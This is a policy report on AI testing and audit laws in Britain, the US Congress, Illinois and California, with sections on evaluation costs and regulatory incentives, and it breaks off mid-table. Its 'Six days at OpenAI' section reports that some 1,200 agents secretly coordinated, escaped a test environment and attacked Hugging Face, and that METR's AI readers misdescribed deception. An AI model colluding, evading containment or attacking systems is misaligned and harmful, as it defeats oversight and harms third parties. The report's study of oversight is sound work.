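Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023. The institute tests models, funds outside research and publishes Inspect, a free, open-source toolkit for running evaluations. Researchers and companies can use Inspect without an agreement with the British government. The institute has also worked with CAISI to assess the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

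The institute is struggling to keep its tests hard enough for new models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that the institute found two OpenAI systems had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. That result is a useful warning about those systems, but a test they can already complete is much less useful for measuring how much better the next model is. The institute will need harder tests whether or not Parliament makes testing compulsory.

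In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that the arrangement should be backed by law. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), praises the institute but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action if the institute considers a model dangerous and the developer disagrees. The committee found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to halt their deployment.

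The government had seemed open to such powers in September, when the minister for AI told the committee's chair that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). But on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. He told the BBC that such a law would be a problem if Britain "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (Corbett, 2026).

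Reynolds argues that Britain relies on the most advanced American systems and so shouldn't make them harder to get, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU's experience partly supports Byrne, because it has imposed a duty to evaluate and most leading Western developers have signed its code. But Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by staying away.

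British officials also worry that a new regulator could lead American companies to stop giving the institute early access to their models. This is more plausible than companies refusing to sell to British customers, because developers earn money from customers but give evaluators early access largely as a favour. They may share less with a body that could later use the information against them. Parliament could make access compulsory, but would find it difficult to force an American company to hand over a model it hadn't yet offered in Britain. An evaluator also needs support from the company's engineers, and a reluctant company could comply with the law while providing very little help.

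The fear that developers might withdraw their cooperation also shows how fragile voluntary testing is. If the government avoids passing a law for that reason, developers already have some influence over British policy.

### The right to test what you buy

Governments can also demand tests as customers, without imposing a duty on every developer. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that almost gave up this option. An AI start-up offered it an early licence for a new product on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. The clause may have been standard text that mattered little to the company, but a less careful customer would have given up the right to check whether the product worked.

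Under two 2025 memos from the White House budget office, American federal agencies must test high-impact AI in realistic conditions before using it, and monitor it afterwards. Their contracts can't prevent them from doing this. Under another memo, M-26-04, agencies ask vendors for evaluation results and model cards, which describe a model and its limitations. Older purchasing rules also let an agency test an initial version of an unproven product before committing to buy it.

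These duties survived the change of administration better than the 2023 order's reporting requirement did. The Trump administration replaced Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single "high-impact" category, but kept much of the required testing. The duties still come from memos, however, which a president can withdraw without asking Congress.

A customer can test whether software improves its own work, which a developer usually can't. Ho and colleagues describe a randomised trial of an AI assistant that helped staff in Colorado establish the facts in claims for benefits. Staff liked it, and the results were better than past performance. But the staff who used it weren't faster than a control group without it, although their decisions may have been more consistent. If the state had relied on a satisfaction survey or a before-and-after comparison, it could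 have bought the assistant for a time saving that it didn't deliver.

Few agencies seem ready to do such trials, and those without evaluators can't make much use of a contractual right to evaluate. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 uses of AI that affected people's rights in 2024, including facial recognition. None of them appears in its evaluation plan for 2025, though the department may have tested some outside the plan. The Treasury has more than 100,000 staff but fewer than five full-time evaluation specialists.

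Purchasing rules also apply only to products that governments buy, and testing under them mostly checks whether those products do what they were bought to do. An agency buying software to summarise documents has little reason to check whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power grid.

### How voluntary is it?

The American and British work suggests that governments can get better testing methods without making testing compulsory. Public money, skilled staff and cooperative developers were enough to produce a shared toolkit, tests on hidden data and a clear account of what evaluators still can't do. The EU made testing a legal duty and still had to pay contractors to build evaluations.

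However, comparing these countries with ones that have a legal duty doesn't isolate the duty's effect. CAISI's predecessor announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when the 2023 order was still in force. Since August 2025 the leading developers have also had to evaluate their most capable models for the EU, and can use some of the same tests in both places. Companies may also cooperate partly in the hope of avoiding a stricter law, and might have shared less without these pressures.

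Voluntary testing also gives governments incomplete information, because developers can choose which models to submit and when. Those that expect the worst results have the strongest reason not to submit. New York's bias audits had the same flaw, since employers could avoid publishing bad results. More funding for CAISI would improve its tests, but wouldn't give it the right to test a model without the developer's consent.

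### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who would do the testing and what a developer would have to show.

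| Proposal | Who would test | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | An evaluation, but no binding federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a draft by Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the company | A model that meets government safety standards, tested before internal use as well as before release |

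The MONITOR Act would turn a request for early access into a condition of release, whereas the June order leaves companies free to release a model without taking part. This difference is hard to reconcile with Hashim and colleagues' claim that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on the kind of private verifier that California plans to approve. The government would need to hire fewer specialists, but developers might look for a lenient verifier, particularly under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding safety standards for the models. Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act wouldn't depend on developers for business, and they could compare results from several companies. But the government would have to recruit enough of them, and they could miss problems if they came to rely on a company's staff for explanations.

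The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest, but criticise it for delaying most of its measures by 18 months, a very long time in AI. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately. CAISI could use the delay to train evaluators and improve its methods, an advantage that Hashim and colleagues don't discuss. Eighteen months may not be enough, given that Europe's committee has been working on its AI standards for more than five years.

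A more modest bill, the TEST AI Act, would require the government to develop tests but not require companies to take them. Senators from both parties backed the bill, which was introduced in May 2025 and would have NIST use pilot testbeds to develop measurement standards (AIP's *Testing and Evaluation Systems for Trusted Artificial Intelligence (TEST) AI Act*). This would help with the shortage of sound methods, but developers could ignore the results.

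The SAFE AI Act's most ambitious provision would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how quickly they increase the inputs to development. Inputs such as computing power are fairly easy to count. But to enforce a limit on capabilities, CAISI would have to measure how much better one model is than the last, and CAISI itself lists finding valid ways to do that as an open question.

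## Audit laws in Illinois and California

While Congress debates its proposals, Illinois and California have passed their own laws on checking frontier developers. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, although there is no agreed way to audit a frontier AI company. California first required developers to disclose their safety practices, and is now preparing to approve expert testers that developers may hire but don't have to. No audit has taken place under either system yet. The best evidence of what these audits will involve comes from a voluntary investigation at OpenAI, which was expensive and depended heavily on the company's help.

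### What Illinois auditors will check

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Much of it resembles earlier laws in California and New York, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that neither of those states requires an audit. Legislators had little time to work out what an AI auditor should do. Senators filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May and passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House approved it 110–0 on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

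The audit duty applies to a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The company must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

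In the framework, the company explains how it decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies and how it uses outside assessors. The framework also covers the risks of using the company's models internally. The company chooses the tests and the danger thresholds.

The auditor checks whether the company complied with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also covers the reports a company publishes with each new model, the summaries of internal risks it sends to the state, and a ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk. It doesn't include the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. The auditor must describe any material deviation, recommend improvements and assess the company's internal controls, but doesn't have to test any models.

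### A reason to promise less

Suppose two companies worry that their models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Company A promises in its framework to run a trial with 60 volunteers, half of them using the model, before each major release. It recruits only 40 for one release, and the auditor reports a material deviation. Company B promises "appropriate expert evaluations" and asks two biologists to try its model for an afternoon, and the auditor reports no material deviation. Company A has much better evidence about its model, but only Company A broke the law, because the Act penalises a company for not following its own framework.

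The Act therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, though it also contains some protection against this. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so critics would notice if Company A copied Company B. The ban on misleading claims may also help. If Company B announced that its model gave no useful help with pathogens, the auditor could ask whether an afternoon's work supported that claim. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it is hard to call a weak test unreasonable when nobody has agreed on what a strong one looks like.

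The penalties are small for companies of this size. A company can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company at the threshold of $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. Only the state's attorney general can sue. A company can still release a model after a bad audit, so the law is unlikely to delay many products directly. A critical public report could worry customers and insurers, though.

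### Who picks the auditor, and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the company advice. It also doesn't limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor. Illinois auditors will therefore have the same reason to be lenient as New York's.

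Illinois has better rules on access than New York, where auditors often struggled to get data from software companies. An Illinois auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes. But the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, and may do so to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It must explain what it removed as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version.

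Each audit report must describe the auditor's methodology, so outside researchers could compare methods if companies redact lightly. State officials don't have to make that comparison. From 2029, the emergency agency must write a yearly report on safety incidents, but it doesn't have to collect lessons from the audits.

### Standards borrowed from accountants

Illinois auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The term "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it refers to detailed professional rules on planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent. Financial auditors also rely on separate accounting rules, which define terms such as revenue and debt. Without those rules, two careful auditors could disagree about whether the same company made a profit.

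AI auditors can borrow much from the rules on planning and evidence. But they have no equivalent of the accounting rules, because experts haven't agreed on how to measure a model's hacking ability or what level of ability is dangerous. The Act doesn't create a body to settle these questions. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't settle them either, because it leaves the choice of tests and risk levels to the company.

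The first Illinois audits will therefore probably consist mostly of checking records. An auditor could still catch a company that publicly promised a safety test and then skipped it. But Illinois has not given any agency the job of rejecting poor audits the way the FDA rejected poor drug trials, so auditors and developers could settle on easy audits and call them best practice.

Auditors have about 18 months from the law's signing to prepare before audits start in January 2028. Europe's committee on high-risk AI took more than five years to publish its first standard for the AI Act.

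### California starts with disclosure

California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in 2025 and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An earlier version would also have required them to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, but legislators removed that requirement.

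The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, reports that audit requirements were also dropped from bills on health care software and companion chatbots. The committee's explanation is that legislators were interested in audits but had no framework for deciding who could do them, which standards to apply and how to hold auditors accountable.

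*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends starting with disclosure. It argues that AI changes so quickly that acting early may lock in a bad policy, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and the state can then check their claims and write better rules. The report traces this approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and accepts that the state still needs more capable evaluators.

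Requiring disclosure first is a reasonable way to learn, as long as verification follows. Illinois and New York copied much of SB 53, which suggests that requiring disclosure was politically easier than requiring testing. But an auditor is more likely than a reader to find what a company left out of its account of its own tests.

### How SB 813 shrank

California's next step was a law to qualify the testers. SB 813 changed so much on its way through the legislature that the final version has little in common with the first. The official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show the main stages:

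| Version | Who would approve testers | Who would choose the standards | What else it contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | The attorney general | Each private certifier, in a plan for the attorney general to approve | Legal protection for developers with certified models |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | Each independent verification organisation, in a plan for the commission | No legal protection for developers |
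| June 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | The commission, with a minimum standard and an advanced one | Procedures for suspending bad auditors |
| September 2026, as enacted | The Government Operations Agency | Working groups help to identify standards, and verifiers must know which methods to use | No commission |

The 2025 version came close to the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed, in which licensed private regulators compete for customers. Certification would have been voluntary, but developers would have had a strong reason to seek it. If a certified model hurt someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise.

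This protection could have led developers to pay for a lot of testing. It could also have led them to choose the most lenient certifier, since any certificate would have given them the same advantage in court. The attorney general would have set minimum requirements and rules on conflicts of interest, and certifiers could have withdrawn certificates from unsafe models. Even so, if a certifier had mistakenly approved a badly tested model, the people harmed by the model would have borne much of the loss.

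The official summaries show that the protection was removed but don't explain why. In July 2026 the committee proposed a weaker substitute, under which an audit would be relevant evidence in a lawsuit but wouldn't decide the outcome.

The commission was dropped from the bill later that summer. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that seven people couldn't have the expertise to oversee standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity. It also complained that the bill didn't make clear whether the commission's standards would be advice or, in effect, regulation. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that such objections had some influence.

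Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up the system for selecting and regulating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO must show expertise both in assessing the risks of AI and in identifying the metrics and methods behind its assessment. This is an advantage over the Illinois law, which requires experience and technical expertise but doesn't require anyone to justify the choice of test. Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the legislature, starting at least 12 months after its approval. An earlier version would have required these reports to discuss whether existing evaluation resources were adequate, which would have given legislators a regular list of what testers still can't do.

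The system's weakness is that it depends on developers choosing to seek approval. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer confident of a good result may pay for an IVO's approval as advertising, while one with something to hide need not seek it.

### A register of auditors

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws in September, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists both as formally enacted on 9 September. Registered auditors will have to meet standards of independence, transparency and integrity. The 2025 version of the bill also allowed the public to report an auditor's misconduct to the state.

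The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) estimates that the register of auditors, as then planned, would cost the state $5–10 million a year. A register may keep out dishonest auditors, which New York's law never did, but it doesn't improve the tests that auditors use.

Independence will also be difficult because so few people know this field well. Of the Carnegie report's 13 writers, one has since joined Anthropic and another has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which advised on the state's latest AI safety proposals. Neither move is improper. But if the people qualified to audit a developer often hope to work for it, a rule against owning its shares won't make them independent. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis, *AB 1405*, records amendments to restrict movement between auditors and the companies they audit.

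The two laws may complement each other. California's deadline for its IVO system is the day Illinois's audit duty begins. A developer subject to the Illinois law could hire a California-approved IVO to show that its auditor is competent. This would give IVOs customers that California's law doesn't provide. Neither law requires this arrangement, and it won't help with the first Illinois audits if California misses its deadline.

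### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That summer, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, study the agents' behavior. No audit law required the investigation, but it gives some idea of what a serious examination of a frontier developer involves.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers, one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

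The researchers received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and one million of them is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. The team therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per record, excluding salaries. METR took no payment from OpenAI.

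The agents that did the reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check properly. The researchers caught some serious errors. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described a deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

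An auditor could avoid this conflict by using a competitor's model, but few developers would send confidential records to a rival. Running an open-weight model on the developer's own computers would keep the records private, though the auditor might have to accept a less capable model. The Illinois law lets a developer forbid copying and require auditors to work at its offices, so auditors there are likely to face the same choice. If nobody prepares an alternative, auditors may use a company's own AI for much of its audit.

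The case also shows why access matters. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limitations, OpenAI invited the team back and provided a much fuller set, and METR substantially revised its report. To test whether the new set was complete, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. This is a good technique for any auditor because it doesn't rely on the company's description of its own data, though it assumes that the messages, which also came from OpenAI, are genuine.

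OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It and METR agreed in advance on seven questions, including one that OpenAI requested. The investigators didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the arrangement, though METR says any important removals are made clear in the report.

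METR wants developers to keep inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and it admits that this affected some of its decisions while editing the report, though it stands by the conclusions. A legal duty to undergo audits would ease this pressure, because developers would have to let an auditor in every year whether or not they liked the last report. But they could still hire a different auditor, and an Illinois audit doesn't have to investigate how a model behaved in an incident.

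### Saying how hard the auditor looked

An "independent audit" could mean a week of interviews or a year of close inspection. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish such audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, which is well beyond what auditors can do today. They recommend the lowest level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

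METR's six-day review, which used an agreed list of questions and data selected by the company, would rank near the bottom of this scale. This is not a criticism of METR, which explained the review's limits in detail. The levels would let readers see those limits quickly. A future law could also require a particular level, whereas Illinois requires only "demonstrated competence".

Even the highest level can't fix a bad test, though. The proposal came out in January 2026, months before Illinois wrote its audit requirement, so the Illinois law didn't cause it. California's earlier attempts to require audits may have encouraged such work, but researchers had been discussing AI audits for years.

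### Industry's objections

Trade associations mostly oppose audit requirements, but OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that would face the audits, backed the Illinois bill.

The associations' strongest argument is that the auditing field is "virtually non-existent", as the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other groups wrote in a letter against AB 1405. They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality, clear standards and legal liability for misconduct. These demands are sensible, and they are a fair criticism of Illinois, which will require audits with few of these safeguards in place. They are a weaker reason to oppose California's laws, which were meant to start providing them. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported SB 813, wrote that the lack of consistent testing requirements and the lack of standards for testers both become "harder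 to defend" as AI improves.

The Chamber would rather leave standards to established bodies that bring together thousands of experts over many years. Such bodies have far more technical knowledge than a small commission, but they can be slow. The EU relied on them for its high-risk rules and had to postpone the law. Supporters of SB 813 wanted a permanent commission because it could revise its standards without waiting for a new statute. The legislature's compromise, an agency advised by working groups, may be quicker than a standards body, but it will have less authority than a standards body or a permanent commission.

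TechNet also fears that each state will develop its own idea of best practice, leading to technically incompatible requirements. It cited an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. So far the main laws are fairly similar. Illinois, California and New York use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Illinois will let developers comply through an equivalent federal regime that includes independent audits. The risk is greater for the audits, since two states could accept the same framework but disagree about what an auditor must do to check it.

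In 2024 Anthropic expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought that companies, governments and researchers should first experiment to find out what worked. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could accelerate the others. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed.

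Anthropic's proposal is tougher than the Illinois law in one respect, since it would require an outside evaluator to publish its opinion of the developer's risk report, including whether it disagreed with the conclusions. Company B's afternoon with two biologists would look much worse under that rule. Anthropic also suggests licensing evaluators and paying them from a common fund. It may gain from strict rules because it could afford such a system more easily than a small competitor, but that doesn't make the details less useful.

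### California turns towards compulsory testing

California's voluntary approach may not last. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments, Newsom issued an executive order in September directing agencies to draft tougher rules. The order revived a proposal for a "kill switch" for dangerous models, which was part of a bill he vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. Newsom also directed agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

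The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It should also be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

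These proposals would fix the main weakness of SB 813 by requiring companies to use IVOs. State-set baselines would also help with vague promises, because Company B could no longer choose its own standard. But applying the rules to every AI company would require far more evaluators than Illinois needs, since Illinois exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less. Testing during training is also harder, because an evaluator would have to judge a model that is still changing, and a developer might have to pause expensive computers while it waited for the result.

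Xavier Becerra, who takes over as governor in January 2027, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). If the legislature makes testing compulsory from 2027, the state might not have approved any IVOs by then, and California would have the same gap as Illinois. Legislators could avoid this by delaying the requirement until enough IVOs are ready. But developers would then benefit from a slow approval process, so the law would also need a final deadline.

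## What testing requirements cost and whether they slow AI development

Opponents of testing laws assume that the costs, such as computers left idle during a test, hold companies back. In 1991 Michael Porter, an economist at Harvard Business School, argued that strict pollution rules can instead make companies more competitive. Later research supports only a weaker version of his claim. Companies do invent better ways to comply, but the gains from these inventions often don't cover the cost of complying.

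### The Porter hypothesis

Porter saw pollution as a sign of waste. A factory that has to cut its emissions may discover that it was throwing away useful materials. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) separates three versions of the argument. In the weak version, regulation leads companies to innovate. In the strong version, the innovations more than cover the cost of complying. In the narrow version, flexible rules encourage more innovation than rules that dictate a technology.

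Critics of the strong version ask why a company would need a law to make it do something profitable. One reply is that managers put off changes that cost money now and raise profits later. Another is that rivals can copy the results of research, so each company does too little of it. The second reply fits AI testing well, because a developer that invents a better hacking test pays the whole cost, but its competitors can use the test as soon as it is public.

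The EU's carbon market, which began in 2005, provides good evidence for the weak version. It covered only companies with a large enough installation, so researchers could compare nearly 3,500 regulated companies with more than 4,000 similar exempt ones. LSE's *Has the EU ETS induced low-carbon innovation?* reports that the two groups had patented at similar rates before 2005. Afterwards the regulated companies filed about 10% more low-carbon patents than they would have without the market. Calel and Dechezleprêtre, in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, found that the increase didn't crowd out their other patents. But these companies produced only about a tenth of Europe's low-carbon innovation, so the increase across Europe was about 1%.

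An older American study by Jaffe and Palmer, which Ambec and colleagues review, found that a 1% rise in spending on pollution control was associated with a 0.15% rise in research spending. It found no clear effect on the total number of patents, though several studies that counted only environmental patents found an effect.

The evidence for the strong version is weaker. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) used nearly 1.2 million observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. It found that stricter air quality rules were associated with a fall of about 2.6% in the productivity of polluting plants that stayed open. Ambec and colleagues' review also describes a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven countries, which found that regulation encouraged innovation and that innovation improved business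 results, but not by enough to cover the direct cost of the rules. *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector* (Herzer, 2025) points out that this survey relied on how important managers thought the rules were, which may differ from how strict they were.

Some gains may take years to appear. In 17 Quebec industries, stricter rules reduced productivity in the first year, but by the fourth year the gains had more than made up for the loss. Still, *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications and found that the most likely result was no statistically significant effect in either direction. *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) found a similar pattern in 84 highly cited papers, which confirmed the weak version of the hypothesis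 most often and rejected the other two versions much more often.

A law requiring AI testing can be worth having even if every company loses money on it, as long as it prevents enough harm. The case for testing therefore doesn't depend on the strong version, which is needed only to support a promise that testing will make the AI industry more profitable. But the expectation that a legal duty will produce better tests does depend on the weak version.

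Even the weak version may not apply to AI, because pollution is much easier to measure. An engineer who invents a better filter can weigh the soot it catches. For AI, the measurements still need to be invented, so a company may respond to a testing law by finding a cheaper test that the regulator will accept. The pollution research therefore gives reason to expect that testing laws will lead to more work on AI tests, but not necessarily to better ones.

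### What an evaluation costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per run, but putting one frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. Doing so five times to see how much the score varies would cost about $14,000, which may help explain why so few benchmark results come with uncertainty estimates.

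Agents are expensive to test because they take many steps. *AI Agents That Matter* reports that the developers of SWE-Agent, a coding agent, capped each run at $4, enough for hundreds of thousands of tokens. The cost also depends on the set-up, meaning the software that connects the model to its tools. Hugging Face describes a $22,000 comparison of set-ups in which the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold. If a law names a benchmark but not the set-up, the required test could therefore cost, for example, $100 or $3,300.

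These sums are small for the largest developers. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, put the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several state laws, at roughly $100 million in 2023. The $400,000 in computing credits for METR's investigation at OpenAI would add 0.4% to that cost. In the FAR.AI talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a speaker estimated that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. The talk also gives a reason not to economise too much, which is that an expensive test today can show what many people will be able to afford later. Spending more on running a model makes it more capable, and the same capability soon becomes cheaper.

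Computing is only part of the bill:

| Cost | What makes it expensive | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Long agent tasks, repeated runs | The developer, or an evaluator using donated credits |
| Experts | Designing tests, grading answers, running trials with people | The developer, or a government with its own testers |
| Data | Writing new questions, keeping them secret and replacing those that become too easy | The developer, researchers or taxpayers |
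| Delay | Sales and useful work lost while a product waits | The developer and its customers |

The people involved in a test can easily cost more than the computing. Suppose a company tests whether its model helps beginners plan dangerous biology experiments, and pays 60 volunteers $500 a day for ten days. Their time costs $300,000 before the company pays anyone to design the trial or grade the results.

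Delay could cost companies more than all other testing expenses combined. If a new model would add $5 million a day in profit, the 20 business days (28 calendar days) that the EU's Code suggests for most tests could cost $140 million. This is an upper limit, because evaluators can work while the company prepares the launch, and many customers will still buy the model a month later. Customers also lose from delay, as American patients did when drugs reached Britain years before the United States. No good estimate exists yet of how long testing laws have delayed AI releases, so claims that they do or don't seriously slow development are mostly guesses.

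Fixed costs burden small companies most, because a test costs about the same however many customers the model has. A $2 million testing programme would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million, but 10% at one with $20 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller companies. The EU's high-risk rules apply to much smaller developers, such as a start-up selling hiring software.

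High compliance costs can drive small products out of a market. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper which found that the EU's data protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's Play Store to leave, and reduced the benefit to consumers in that market by about a third. That law doesn't mainly require testing, and some of the apps may have been mishandling people's data. But a testing law with high fixed costs could have a similar effect.

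### Letting AI do the paperwork

O'Keefe and Frazier usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI will make regulation cheaper. AI agents can already do some of the work of attacking other models to find weaknesses, running benchmarks, tracking changes in the law and drafting reports. As agents improve, demonstrating the same level of safety should cost less.

They propose an "automatability trigger" for some duties, which would keep a law from taking effect until software can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting certain models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) without permission. It would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and could either raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost of engineering one. Testing for this ability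 now requires human experts, whom a large company can afford but a small one may not.

The law would take effect one month after the US Commerce Secretary found that an automated test:

- could identify the models covered, with rates of false alarms and misses no higher than 1%
- was available to every regulated company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model
- produced a summary that people could easily review

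The trigger would cap the cost for everyone, whereas a computing threshold only limits the law to companies that can probably afford to comply. The trigger could also encourage firms to build the test, since they would know that customers were waiting to buy it.

O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several problems. Dangerous models might arrive before the automated test does, so the law would not be in effect when the public most needs it. Officials would struggle to predict how much money the software would save. Some expenses and delays would remain however capable AI became, including those from tests that need human judgment and any fixed waiting period before release.

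The 1% limit on misses would also be very hard to check. To be 95% confident that the test met it, the government would have to try the test on about 299 models known to be dangerous and see no misses. It would probably struggle to find that many, and building them for the purpose would be a bad idea. METR's AI readers also made mistakes at OpenAI, which is another reason for caution.

The trigger also weakens the main argument for testing laws, which is that a duty to test gives companies a reason to develop tests. A developer that dislikes the law benefits if nobody develops a working test. Independent firms might still build one, but they would be betting on a market that won't exist until an official activates the duty. A trigger makes more sense for reporting and record-keeping, where success is easy to recognise, than for tests of dangerous abilities.

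### How two failing models can pass

A cheap test is of little use if companies can pass it without improving their systems. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, worked out mathematically which rules prevent this. In their model, the regulator sees a system's results but not how it works. A company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator wants companies with failing systems to expect a loss and stay out, and companies with passing systems to expect a profit and enter.

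Suppose a rule demands at least 70% accuracy in each of two groups of people. A company has two models that fail, and it switches between them at random:

| | Group A | Group B | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 60% | 60% | 75% |
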